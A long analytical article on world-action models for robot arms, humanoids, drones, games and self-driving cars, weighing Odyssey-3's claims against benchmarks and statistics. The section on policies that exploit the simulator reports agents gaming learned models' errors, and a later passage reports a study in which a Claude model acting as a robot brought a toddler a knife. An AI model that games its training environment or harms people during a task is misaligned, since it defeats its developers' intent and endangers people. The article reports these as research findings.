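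Odyssey-3 also learns from video first, but a separate decoder reads actions from its internal representation. The launch coverage left out whether Odyssey's robots also have to generate a future before each movement. This matters because generating video takes a lot of computation. Black Forest Labs found that Cosmos 3 Nano, which has 16 billion parameters, needs about 4.7 times as much processing time as π0.5 for each second of motion on the same chip.

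Black Forest Labs built FLUX 3 Action to reduce that computation. It pretrained the model on video, images and audio, trained it further on video and actions together, and then fine-tuned it for a particular robot. The model has 7 billion parameters, and anyone can download its trained weights. One version generates a chunk in a single denoising step. Another needs more steps but reproduces the effect of *guidance*, a technique that makes the output follow the instruction more closely, without the usual need to run the network twice per step. The single-step version takes less processing time per second of motion than π0.5, even though it also predicts video.

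The categories are less distinct than they sound. Nvidia built Cosmos 3 from a pretrained vision-language model, so it did not learn about the world from video alone. DreamZero, another world-action model with open weights, has 14 billion parameters, the same as Odyssey-3.

### One policy trained on many bodies

Developers can train a single policy on recordings from many robots instead of adding machines one at a time. CrossFormer, an early example from 2024, was a transformer that controlled arms, wheeled robots, walking robots and small drones, with separate output layers for different kinds of control. This approach relies on recordings that include actions, and such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video.

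Nvidia tested how much data from one type of machine improves predictions for another by training models on pairs of data sets and comparing them with models trained on one set alone. For WidowX, a small robot arm, the model trained only on the arm's own data had an error of 0.213 in its predicted actions. Adding recordings from a Google robot cut the error to 0.103, and adding recordings from cars cut it to 0.106.

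Oddly, driving data helped the arm almost as much as data from another robot did. Extra training may explain part of this, since the mixed models ran for twice as many steps to see the same amount of WidowX data. But Nvidia also tried adding two small data sets from Franka arms, with 23 and 4 hours of recordings, and the error of those models fell only to about 0.19, even though they had just as many extra steps. The amount of added data seems to have mattered more here than how closely the other machine resembled the arm.

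Adding robot data barely changed how well the model predicted driving video, although it reduced the error in the predicted driving actions. All these scores compare predictions with recordings, so a smaller error does not guarantee that a robot arm will complete more tasks.

Nvidia also found that training on first-person recordings of people improved later video predictions for AgiBot robots. This is encouraging for Odyssey, which licenses footage of people at work. However, Nvidia's recordings included tracked head and hand movements, which ordinary footage lacks.

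### Results on RoboLab-120 and RoboArena

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboLab-120, which tests robot policies on 120 simulated tasks. In each task, an arm follows a written instruction to pick up and place household objects. The policies are trained on real DROID recordings and encounter the simulated scenes only in the test, so it is hard to score well by memorising the simulator. The arm tries each task repeatedly, and the main score is the share of attempts that succeed.

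RoboArena tests policies on real robot arms. Anyone with the DROID equipment can choose a task, run two policies without knowing which is which, and then judge which did better. The website combines these judgements into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. Nvidia reported that Cosmos 3's policy ranked first on 30 May 2026. The ranking only compares policies with each other, so the top policy could still fail often.

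The RoboLab scores below are for ordinary instructions, neither especially vague nor especially detailed.

| Policy | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, with built-in guidance | World-action model | 7 billion | 42.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action, single step | World-action model | 7 billion | 38.3% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World-action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| BiMind v0.1 | VLA | Not given | 33.3% |
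| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World-action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | World-action model | 4 billion | 22.9% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 3 billion | 15.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |

(Black Forest Labs gives its best result as 42.2% in the text and 42.92% in a table on the same page.)

World-action models hold the top places, but predicting video does not guarantee a good score. DreamZero did worse than π0.5 despite having four times as many parameters. Small differences in score are weak evidence, because Nvidia ran 10 attempts at each of the 120 tasks, and with 1,200 attempts the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The single-step FLUX model's 1.5-point lead over Cosmos 3 Nano could easily be luck, while the other FLUX version's 5.4-point lead probably is not.

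The best model still fails more than half the time on simple household tasks. With vague instructions, Cosmos 3 Nano's score falls from 36.8% to 20.6%, and π0.5's from 28.0% to 15.2%. A successful attempt can also include errors. In one that Yang and colleagues describe, the arm dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake before it finished the job.

Both benchmarks use the DROID set-up, so neither tests whether one base model can run an arm, a car and a drone. The launch results Popa reported for Odyssey-3 did not include a score on either benchmark. A score would show how Odyssey's base model compares with others on the same arm and public data.

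### Does video reduce the need for demonstrations?

Odyssey argues that building on a world model leaves the decoder less to learn from expensive demonstrations. A decoder that starts from raw pixels must use them to learn what a cup is, how it moves and which commands will pick it up. If predicting video has already taught the base model about objects and motion, as Cameron argued, the decoder only has to learn the commands.

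The argument is plausible, but needing only "tens of hours" of arm data does not prove it, because the tasks may have been easy enough to learn from that much data with any good base. Odyssey could test this by training the same decoder on the same demonstrations with three bases: Odyssey-3, a network of the same size pretrained on images and text, and an untrained copy of Odyssey-3. The untrained copy would have to be trained along with its decoder, because freezing its random parameters would unfairly favor Odyssey-3.

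The company would then repeat the test with 3, 10 and 30 hours of demonstrations. If Odyssey-3 did as well with 10 hours as the untrained network did with 30, video pretraining would have saved 20 hours of demonstrations. Telling an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 attempts with each policy, so nine policies would need 720 attempts. At a minute each, the attempts would take 12 hours of robot time, plus the time to put the objects back, which is a small experiment for a company that has raised $310 million.

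In the closest published comparison, Nvidia trained two policies on the same DROID data. One started from Cosmos 3 after general pretraining on images and video, and the other from a later version that had also learned from the actions of cars, robots and people. The first succeeded in 28.1% of RoboLab attempts and the second in 36.8%. Both policies have the same architecture, so the comparison shows the value of the additional training, although Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* calls it clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture. The additional training also included carefully selected videos of robots and driving, so the action data may not account for all of the improvement.

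The policy that scored 28.1% had seen robot actions only in DROID, yet it matched π0.5, which was also trained on recordings from many other robots. The video training may have made up for the missing robot data. But Cosmos 3 Nano is also almost five times the size of π0.5 and began as a vision-language model, and either difference could explain the result. *OpenWAM* (2026), a Stanford University project, identifies this as a general problem, because world-action models tend to differ in their video network, training signals and generation method all at once. Its framework lets researchers try different ways of generating actions on one shared video network. Testing Odyssey's argument instead requires changing the base model and keeping everything else the same.

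Nvidia's results on an unfamiliar robot suggest that a better base model may mainly save training time. In LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks, the version with action training succeeded in 24.6% of attempts after 500 training steps, while the version without it always failed. After 2,000 steps, the scores were 97.4% and 95.2%. The gap may have narrowed partly because the test is too easy by then. Yang and colleagues criticise LIBERO for using nearly identical scenes in training and testing. Nvidia also varied only the number of training steps, not the hours of demonstrations, so the result is little help in estimating how many recordings a new machine needs.

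Odyssey could extend this comparison if Odyssey-3 had a separate stage of training on actions, like the one Cameron described for Odyssey-2 Max. Training decoders on the model from before and after that stage would show how much of the benefit comes from training on video and how much from recorded actions.

### From a few examples to none

Cameron's aim of needing only one example per machine, and eventually none, is still a long way off. At 10 frames a second, a single 20-second demonstration contains 200 image-action pairs, compared with 1.08 million in 30 hours.

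One demonstration could still reveal a lot, such as where the camera sits and roughly how far the gripper moves for a given command. It would not show how the arm behaves at its joint limits or under a heavy load. To work from one demonstration, the base model would need to have been trained on data from enough other machines to predict the rest.

With no examples, the model would have to experiment. It could send a small command, watch what moved, and build up a table of commands and their effects. Cosmos 3 already learns a related skill, inferring an action from the change it caused, but it learns this from recordings in which the actions are known. Trial and error is reasonably safe for an arm moving slowly above an empty table. A drone could crash before it learned which commands keep it in the air, and a car could not safely learn what its pedals do in traffic. Both would probably have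 to start in a simulator.

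## What the arms, humanoids, drones and game characters did

Odyssey has demonstrated Odyssey-3 on several kinds of machine and in video games, and has given rough training data figures for most of them. Neither Popa nor Darth Sahara reported how many trials Odyssey ran or how many succeeded. The demonstrations therefore show that the model can do these things, but not how reliably.

| Demonstration | Recordings used | Compared with |
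|---|---|---|
| Robot arms pour cereal and wipe a plate | Tens of hours | No comparison reported |
| Two robot arms turn on a lamp | Not reported | No comparison reported |
| Flexion's humanoids work in changed lighting | Tens of hours | Unnamed VLAs |
| Drones fly indoors | Not reported | No comparison reported |
| A policy plays Grand Theft Auto V | About two hours | No comparison reported |
| The same policy rides a horse and a motorcycle in two other games | Nothing further | No comparison reported |

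### Robot arms

Pouring cereal and wiping a plate are sensible tests for a world model because rules for either are hard to write. Cereal stays in the box until the box reaches a certain angle, then a lot slides out at once, so the arm has to start tilting back before the bowl is full. Wiping depends on how hard the cloth presses on the plate, which a camera barely shows, so a policy that works from images has to judge the pressure from signs such as how the cloth bunches up.

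A success rate for these tasks would also need a definition of success. If an arm gets most of the cereal into the bowl but spills some on the table, one team might count that as a success and another as a failure.

It is unclear whether Odyssey used tens of hours of demonstrations for each task or for all of them together. 羅 (2026), in *機器人會自己插電 美新創估1年內進家庭*, wrote that tens of hours are enough for the model to learn to control different arms, which suggests a shared total. The difference matters because a single easy task takes very little data. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained four policies to pick up and put down an object with a cheap arm, with other objects in the way. One policy, ACT, started from scratch and succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. At 17 seconds each,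 the average in the DROID recordings, 100 demonstrations would take less than half an hour.

Tens of hours would be a lot of data for one task of that kind, even without a base model. Pouring and wiping are probably harder, but Odyssey's figure is impressive only if the recordings covered a wide range of tasks, objects and rooms.

Some robots now work without demonstrations. In AMP1, a general-purpose AI model controls the arm directly and adjusts its actions during the task. According to Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026), AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on RoboLab-120, about twice the best score for a world-action model. Needing few demonstrations is therefore less of an advantage than it would have been a year ago, although a general-purpose model may be slower or more expensive to run.

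### Recovery from missed grasps

Odyssey also says that the arms recovered from errors that were not in the demonstrations. Popa gave the example of a missed grasp, and 羅 mentioned picking up a dropped object. If this is right, the recoveries matter more than the tasks themselves, because imitation learning usually handles such situations badly.

However, tens of hours of remote control probably contain plenty of corrections, because people miss too, especially when steering a gripper from a distance. If 30 hours hold about 6,500 attempts, and operators missed and retried in 2% of them, the data would include 130 examples of recovery. Engineers often remove failed attempts from their data, but an attempt where the operator missed once and then finished the task looks like a success.

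The policy can also recover from some failures without detecting them. Suppose the gripper closes beside a cereal box and then opens again. The box is still on the table and the gripper is empty, so the camera image is almost the same as at the start of the task. The policy does what it learned to do at the start and reaches for the box.

Just before the gripper opens, it has closed on nothing and the box is still standing on the table. This never happens in a clean demonstration, so a policy that has only learned a sequence of movements might carry on, lift the empty gripper over the bowl and tip it. To recover, the policy has to open the gripper and go back.

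Odyssey could test the claim with recordings it already has. Its engineers could use the recorded controls to easily find all attempts in which the gripper closes, opens and closes again, delete them, and retrain the decoder. They would then have to cause errors deliberately, for example by moving the box two centimetres just as the gripper closes, because if the policy misses only 5% of its grasps, there would be only about five chances to observe a recovery in 100 attempts. If the policy still recovered about as often, the deleted corrections could not be the reason.

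Even then, the policy might have learned from the base model's training videos how to recover, since people in them often drop things and pick them up. That would support Odyssey's approach, and training the same decoder on a different base model would show whether Odyssey-3 was responsible. Odyssey also plans work with Poke and Wiggle. The press accounts do not explain the purpose of this work, but it would be most useful for determining where the recoveries come from.

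Other developers build recovery into the system. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connects a vision-language model to a library of humanoid robot skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. The model receives feedback on each skill and can choose a different next step if one fails, so the source of the recovery is clear. Odyssey's claim is more ambitious because nobody designed the recovery, but that also makes it harder to check.

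### The lamp

Cameron described a newer internal demonstration in an interview The Verge published on 5 December. Odyssey had told two robot arms to turn on a lamp. The Verge reported that the model inferred it had to plug the lamp in first. One gripper could not line up the plug with the socket, so it passed the plug to the other arm to turn it round, and the arms then completed the task. Cameron said this behaviour emerged from training and that nobody had explicitly instructed the model to do it.

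Passing the plug across is a better example of recovery than retrying a grasp. If a gripper holds a plug at the wrong angle, trying again with the same grip will fail, so the policy has to change its approach.

Still, the operators may have plugged in lamps, or passed objects from one gripper to the other, many times while recording the training data. Neither 송 nor 羅 reported what the recordings contained, how the instruction reached the model, or whether a separate language model broke it down into steps. Repeating the task with the lamp already plugged in would be a simple check, because a policy that had learned a routine, rather than why the plug matters, would reach for the plug anyway instead of going straight to the switch.

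Robots are also much less reliable at tasks with several steps than at single skills. Researchers at Peking University found that a pretrained VLA succeeded at 80% of single manipulation tasks but only 19% of longer tasks that combined them and involved moving around, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Résoudre la manipulation mobile* (2026). Compounding failures can account for a drop of that size, because seven steps that each work 80% of the time all work in only 21% of attempts.

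The lamp task has perhaps six steps: pick up the plug, try the socket, pass the plug across, turn it, insert it and press the switch. If each step worked 95% of the time, the whole task would succeed in 74% of attempts. At 80% per step, that would fall to 26%, but a team that tried ten times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Cameron's account is consistent with either per-step rate.

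### How much ten trials can show

Suppose Odyssey had reported 9 successes in 10 trials. It would be natural to conclude that the policy works 90% of the time, but luck plays a large part in so few trials. If the true success rate is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of at least 9 successes in 10 is

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

At p = 0.555, this comes to 2.5%, so a policy with a lower true rate would rarely do so well. A policy with a true rate of 99.75% would fail at least once in 2.5% of such tests. The range between these two rates is the *95% confidence interval*, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A robot putting away plates would fail with almost half of them at the lower rate and with one in 400 at the higher rate.

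The table gives the same kind of interval for some other results.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 37 in 40 (ACT after 100 demonstrations) | 92.5% | 79.6% to 98.4% |
| 104 in 108 (AMP1 on real robots) | 96.3% | 90.8% to 99.0% |

A single successful demonstration, like the one with the lamp, rules out almost nothing. It is even weaker evidence than the first row describes, because that row assumes the team decided in advance to report the trial whatever happened.

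The intervals apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Ten trials with a cup in the same place are little evidence of how a robot would do with the cup elsewhere. The overall success rate can also be good when the rate on one task is poor. AMP1's 108 trials covered twelve tasks, an average of nine trials per task, and even nine successes in nine trials on one task would be compatible with a true success rate of 66%.

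The researchers who tested ACT and three other policies scored 1,340 attempts in total, using the same set of object positions for every policy. They used a low-cost arm, so expense is not a good reason for Odyssey to report no trial counts.

### Flexion's humanoids

Flexion trained its control policies on top of Odyssey-3 with tens of hours of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. A photograph that Odyssey supplied for the launch shows one of Flexion's humanoids unpacking a crate.

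Odyssey says that Flexion's policies coped with lighting changes that made the tested baselines fail. Darth Sahara described the baselines as standard VLAs but did not say which ones. That report and Popa's both repeat Odyssey's account, and neither quotes Flexion.

Video pretraining could plausibly help a policy cope with changes in lighting. A camera records the light that reaches the lens, which depends on both an object's colour and how brightly it is lit. If a white cup has a brightness of 200 in the image and the grey table 100, halving the light gives the cup the table's old value. A policy that had learned to reach for a patch with a brightness of 200 would then fail. In ordinary video, the light changes as clouds cover the sun and people walk through shadows, while the objects stay the same. To predict such scenes well, a network has to represent the objects separately from the light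 that falls on them.

VLAs also learn from pictures taken in all kinds of light, so it is unclear why they would fail. They may have lost some of their robustness to lighting when engineers fine-tuned them on demonstrations from a single room. A standard remedy is to vary the brightness and colour of the training images at random. A fair comparison would give the baselines the same demonstrations and random image changes as Flexion's policies. It is not known whether they had either.

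A few trials might be enough to support the lighting claim. If Flexion's policy had succeeded in all five attempts and a baseline in none of its five, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because two equally good policies with five successes in total would split them that way only once in 252 cases. But "fail" could also mean that a baseline's success rate dropped from 90% to 60%, which would take far more trials to establish. The results in normal lighting also matter, because if a policy was already bad in good light, its failure in the dark is weak evidence about the effect of lighting.

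Cameron predicted that within a year some households will have humanoids that tidy children's rooms and empty dishwashers, 羅 reported. Reliability could be the obstacle. If a dishwasher holds 40 items and the robot handles each one correctly 99% of the time, something goes wrong in about a third of loads.

Such predictions also have a poor record. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts going back decades. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still think that robots are coming this time, partly because general-purpose AI models have become surprisingly good at controlling them. Cameron's prediction is much easier to fulfill than the minister's, because it would come true if even a few families used such a robot.

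### Drones

Popa reported that Odyssey-3 guided drones indoors. The drone demonstration is the hardest to assess because neither that report nor Darth Sahara's covers the drones' sensors, the amount of training data, the obstacles, the speed or the number of flights.

"Guided" could describe several levels of control. Most drones have a flight controller that keeps them level by adjusting the motors hundreds of times a second. Odyssey-3 might have chosen only a direction and a speed and left the rest to the controller. That would still be useful, but it would be much closer to steering a game character than to controlling the motors.

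Satellite positioning works badly indoors, so the drone needs another way to locate itself. In many laboratories, cameras on the walls track the drone and send it its exact position. If Odyssey's drones used such a system, or a map made in advance, the flights would be weak evidence that they can navigate an unfamiliar building. The evidence would be much stronger if the drones had only their own cameras and had never been in the rooms.

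The obstacles matter as much. A drone can fly down an empty corridor by keeping the walls at equal distances, but in a room with chairs, cables and people, the policy has to predict what will move. A glass door is harder still, because it hardly shows up in an image. Even a perfect record would need many flights to be convincing, because 20 flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of 17%.

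### Video games

Odyssey says it used about two hours of footage to train a policy for Grand Theft Auto V, a game in which players walk and drive around a fictional city. At ten frames a second, two hours would contain 72,000 pairs of images and inputs, far fewer than the robot arms had.

Without further training, the same policy then rode a horse through the American West in Red Dead Redemption 2 and a motorcycle through Hong Kong in Sleeping Dogs. Of the demonstrations, this comes closest to Cameron's goal of an AI that can operate something unfamiliar with no examples. Where Odyssey has disclosed the data it used for physical machines, engineers had to record new data each time.

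The transfer suggests that the base model's internal representation does not depend much on the look of one game. A decoder trained on cars and city streets can be useful on a horse only if the numbers it receives mean similar things in both settings, such as where the path leads and how quickly an obstacle is approaching. If the representation had mainly captured Grand Theft Auto V's colours and textures, the decoder would have produced nonsense in the other two games.

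How much the horse-riding result shows depends on how well and how long the policy rode, since holding down the forward key will also keep a horse moving for a while, at least on open ground. Odyssey could measure how far its policy gets before hitting something, and compare that with a policy that only presses forward and one trained on the same two hours of data without the base model.

Success in a second game is weaker evidence about physical machines, partly because all three games use much the same controls, while a robot arm and a car do not. The key for "forward" means "forward" on foot, on a horse and on a motorcycle, so the decoder had very little to relearn.

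The base model's training data may also have included video of the other two games, since it contained internet video and recordings of keyboard and mouse input, and people have uploaded enormous amounts of gameplay video. "Without further training" probably means only that Odyssey did not train the decoder on the new games. There is usually no such video of a newly built robot.

Games also handle much of what makes physical control difficult. When a player presses a key, the game plays a prepared animation in which the rider never drops the reins. The game engine keeps the motorcycle upright, and a player who crashes can try again a few seconds later. A policy controlling a real motorcycle would have to balance it, cope with loose gravel, and react in time even if the camera image arrived late.

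A model that behaves well in one setting can also behave badly when it has to control a body. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as text and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the text versions. As robots they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results are not estimates of how often such things would happen in a home. Moving from text to a robot is also a bigger change than moving from one game to another. But moving from a game to a real machine may also be harder than it looks, because the policy has to understand surroundings that no designer has simplified for it.

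A closer test of Odyssey's claim would be to train a decoder on one robot arm and then run it, unchanged, on an arm of a different length that accepts the same commands. As with the horse, the controls would be familiar and the body unfamiliar, but the arm would have to grasp real objects.

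## Training a driving policy inside the generated world

A driving policy can't learn by trial and error in real traffic because some of its mistakes would kill people. It can practice more safely on the roads that Odyssey-3 generates. Odyssey has compared policies trained on these generated roads with policies trained on real footage, but most of its other demonstrations didn't include a comparison.

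For example, an auto-rickshaw might pull out from behind a parked bus on a generated street. The policy receives the picture and brakes gently. The world model uses the scene so far and the braking to generate the next moment, in which the rickshaw is closer. After a few more rounds, the car either stops in time or hits the rickshaw. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever worked. Unlike a person on a real road, the policy can face the same situation a thousand times and respond differently each time, because the drive can restart from the same point.

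In reinforcement learning, the aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

aₜ ~ π_θ( · | oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ p̂( · | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

- π_θ is the policy, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- oₜ is what the policy observes at step t, and aₜ is what it does.
- p̂ is the world model. The hat marks it as an estimate of how the real world behaves.
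- r is the reward, which might rise with progress along the route and fall sharply after a collision.
- E is the average over many simulated drives of T steps.

Nothing in these lines refers to the real road, so if p̂ mispredicts how a rickshaw moves, training will find the best policy for that incorrect motion.

A world model also generates pictures without rewards, so another program has to decide whether the car has hit something or left its lane. Developers can avoid the need for rewards by training the policy to copy a teacher's corrections. If the simulated street comes from a real recording, the teacher can look up where the human driver went next and work out how to get back to that path from wherever the policy has strayed. Popa did not report which method Odyssey used.

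### Why copied driving goes wrong

The simpler approach is to copy recorded driving, using the same imitation learning that trains an action decoder for a robot arm. This works well as long as the car stays close to where the human drivers went. But competent drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

Small errors are enough to take the car into situations that the recordings hardly cover, where the policy's next decision is likely to be worse. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour and pointing one degree off course moves sideways by about 17 centimetres every second. In a three-metre lane, an ordinary car has about 60 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in under four seconds. The camera's view stops resembling most of the recordings long before that.

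The length of the drive matters too, because on a longer drive errors have more chances to occur and can last longer. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an error from which it never recovers. In a one-minute drive, an average of 18 of its 600 decisions will be affected by such an error. In two minutes the average is 69 of 1,200, almost four times as many. Practice in a closed loop is valuable mainly because it teaches the policy to recover. If the policy could always recover within a second, the averages would be only about 0.6 and 1.2.

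Copying can also teach a policy the wrong reason for an action. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents an openly published method for training driving policies, treats the "copycat problem" as one of two main difficulties. A copycat policy works out what the car has just been doing and repeats it. If a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, at ten frames a second, repeating the previous action is correct in 299 of the 300 frames. The policy therefore gets an excellent score on the recording, but in a simulator the failure is obvious because the car stays where it is when the light turns green.

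The other difficulty is target point bias, in which the policy relies too much on the next point of its planned route and too little on the road in front of it. KE:SAI addresses both problems in three training stages, which take less than a day on one computer with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The policy has 68 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Odyssey-3, and uses only cameras. It did better than Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, a driving simulator. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected driving data, so a good training method can matter more than the number of hours.

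### The car in India

Popa reported that Odyssey drove a car on real roads in India with a policy trained on about 20 hours of data. The policy worked in a closed loop, with a safety driver ready to take over. India is a demanding place for such a test because cars share many roads with motorcycles, rickshaws, pedestrians and animals, and lane markings are a poor guide to where any of them will go next.

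Alpamayo 1 had 4,000 times as many hours of driving data, although the video used to train Odyssey's base model very likely included plenty of traffic.

Reports disagree on whether the 20 hours were real or simulated driving, and Popa's phrase, "about 20 hours of data", could mean either. If they were real, one car could have recorded them in a few days, covering 500 kilometres at an average of 25 kilometres an hour. That would support Odyssey's claim that a new machine needs little demonstration data. If they were simulated, the figure is almost no evidence of how hard data is to obtain, because a company can produce 20 hours of simulated driving in an hour by running 20 copies of the model. It would instead show that the policy learned quickly, and the achievement would be that a car trained on generated streets could drive on real ones at all.

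One weak reason to favour the first reading is that simulated hours are easy to produce, so a developer who wanted a better policy would have little reason to stop at 20. But Odyssey may have stopped there to compare 20 simulated hours with 20 real ones.

### How good is 77%?

In its main driving result, Odyssey reports that policies trained entirely in the simulator drove about 77% as far between interventions as policies trained on real footage. An intervention is when the safety driver takes over. The simulator-trained policies therefore needed about 30% more interventions per kilometre (1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.30).

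This is a measure of the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used in the real world. A gap of that size would be small for a policy whose whole driving education took place in generated video. How much confidence the number deserves depends on how many interventions lie behind it. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for the ratio runs approximately from

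0.77 ÷ exp(1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) to 0.77 × exp(1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of interventions for the two kinds of policy. With 20 each, the square root is 0.316 and the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.43. The simulator-trained policies could then be less than half as good as the others, or considerably better.

| Interventions for each kind of policy | 95% interval for the ratio |
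|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 to 1.43 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 1.02 |
| 200 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.68 to 0.87 |

To rule out, at this level of confidence, that the two kinds of policy are equally good, the test would need about 113 interventions for each kind. If the policies trained on real footage needed help every five kilometres, that would take about 1,000 kilometres of driving in total. Interventions also come in clusters, because one chaotic junction can cause several, so the true confidence intervals are wider than these.

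The 77% ratio also doesn't show how well either policy drives. It would be the same whether the safety driver took over every 77 kilometres instead of every 100, or every 770 metres instead of every kilometre. Neither Popa nor 송 gave the distances, the routes or the rules for intervening. Odyssey should publish these and the number of interventions. The routes matter because any policy looks good on an empty highway. The rules matter because a nervous safety driver takes over early, and a driver who knows which policy came from the simulator may be more nervous with that one.

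It would also help to know how Odyssey trained the policies it compared. If both learned by imitation, one from generated video and the other from real video, then 77% mostly measures how closely the generated video resembles real video. If the simulator-trained policies also practised in a closed loop while the others only copied recordings, that practice should have made up for some of the simulator's errors. Without it, the errors would have lowered performance by more than 23%.

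For a company that already has recordings, a more useful comparison would include policies trained on both real and simulated data. The company would want to know how much further its cars could go between interventions if it added simulated practice to its real footage. Simulated practice could still add a lot even if training on it alone works less well than training on real footage alone.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

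Errors in a simulator do more harm than errors in a film, because training favors policies that score higher by exploiting them. If 100 policies all have a true score of 70, and a simulator's scores are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, the policy with the best simulated score will appear to score about 95 on average. A developer who picks that policy has selected for the simulator's errors, because its true score is still 70. Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of selection over far more than 100 candidates.

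Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a level of the video game Doom, in which the player has to survive fireballs thrown by monsters. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the generated monsters from shooting and could make fireballs disappear as they formed, but the same movements didn't work in the real game.

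To fix this, they made the learned model less predictable. With very little randomness, the generated monsters failed to shoot, and the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. With much more randomness, the average fell to 918 steps in the learned model but rose to 1,092 in the real game. With even more, the real-game average dropped to 753. Training worked best when the learned model was random enough to be hard to exploit but still predictable enough for the agent to learn from.

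A driving world model's errors are most dangerous when they involve collisions. World models learn about driving mostly from recordings without crashes, so when a policy drives straight at a parked car, the model may generate a scene in which the car fades away or slides aside. A policy trained there could learn that obstacles will disappear or move out of its way. One way to teach the world model what a collision looks like is to add examples of bad driving from a conventional simulator to its training data.

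The opposite error is less dangerous but still a nuisance. If the model tends to generate pedestrians who step into the road whenever the car speeds up, the policy will learn to drive too slowly.

Some exploits rely on flaws in the simulated images. Before generative models were good enough, developers built driving simulators by warping recorded frames to show the view from a slightly different position. Warping creates flaws that grow with distance from the recorded path, so a policy can use them to tell how far it has strayed and which way to steer back. The policy drives very well in the simulator but loses this cue on the road, because real camera images don't have these flaws.

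Explicit 3D models avoid some inconsistencies of generated video. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues describe a simulator for two-armed robots that predicts a 3D scene and can render it from any camera at more than 50 frames a second. Several cameras on one robot therefore show the same object in the same place. This would also be useful for self-driving cars, since most have cameras on every side. But explicit 3D models still need data. The team warns users of its demo that if they push the robot arms somewhere not covered by the training data, "the cloth will look strange".

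### Using an adversary to find the errors

PROWL, the method Odyssey tested in Minecraft for finding a world model's failures, could expose such mistakes before a driving policy learns to exploit them. Most research that combines agents with world models tries to improve the agent. According to Air Street Press, Hawke thinks improving the world model is the more basic problem, because an agent can't become much better than the model it trains in.

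Güzel and colleagues developed PROWL because of a shortage of rare events, which would affect driving recordings too. If a near-collision happened once every 50 hours on average, 20 hours of recordings would have a 67% chance of containing none.

*Introducing PROWL-1* (Hawke, 2026) reports that, before the extra training, the Minecraft model often moved the view in the wrong direction or ignored the controls. Such failures would be especially harmful in a driving simulator. A driving model could have the same defect and still predict its recordings well, because human drivers nearly always stay in their lanes. The model could usually get the next frame right by keeping the car in its lane, regardless of the steering input. A policy trained in such a model could steer badly without being penalised.

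The agent also discovered a half-turn followed by a dash, a move that nobody had made in the recordings. The original model's picture became incoherent midway through the turn, while the retrained model could generate the whole move. Odyssey chose these examples, so they don't show how often the retrained model still fails.

PROWL stores the failures it finds and ranks them. Once the world model can handle a failure, that failure's priority drops, and training moves on to those it still can't handle. Without the ranking, much of the training would go to what the model already does well.

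Applying the method to driving is difficult because nobody can replay a real street with different steering. A recording shows what happened after the driver braked, but not what would have happened if the driver had swerved. Hawke suggests physics simulators and tests with real robots as other ways to check predictions. For a car, a closed test track with foam obstacles could serve the same purpose, but each check would cost much more than in a game. Popa does not mention PROWL when describing the driving tests.

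Another difference is that the PROWL agent looks for large errors, whereas a driving policy in training benefits from errors that earn it reward, even small ones. If the model draws a parked car 30 centimetres too close to the kerb, the picture barely changes, but the policy can pass cleanly in simulation where it would scrape the car in reality. To find errors like that, the agent's reward would have to depend on the difference between the policy's simulated and real scores, not on how different the pictures are.

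### Generated environments for AI agents

A generated world can train software agents as well as driving policies, a use Popa listed among those Odyssey showed at the launch. An agent might learn to find its way through a building or follow instructions in a game. Programmers have to build every room and write every rule in a conventional training environment, whereas a text description may be enough with a world model.

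The idea predates Odyssey-3, and Odyssey's *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* traces it through several earlier systems. One of them, DIAMOND, used a diffusion model to preserve small visual details that can decide a game, such as a ball a few pixels wide, which is easy to lose in compression. The method worked for old Atari games and could also simulate a 3D shooter.

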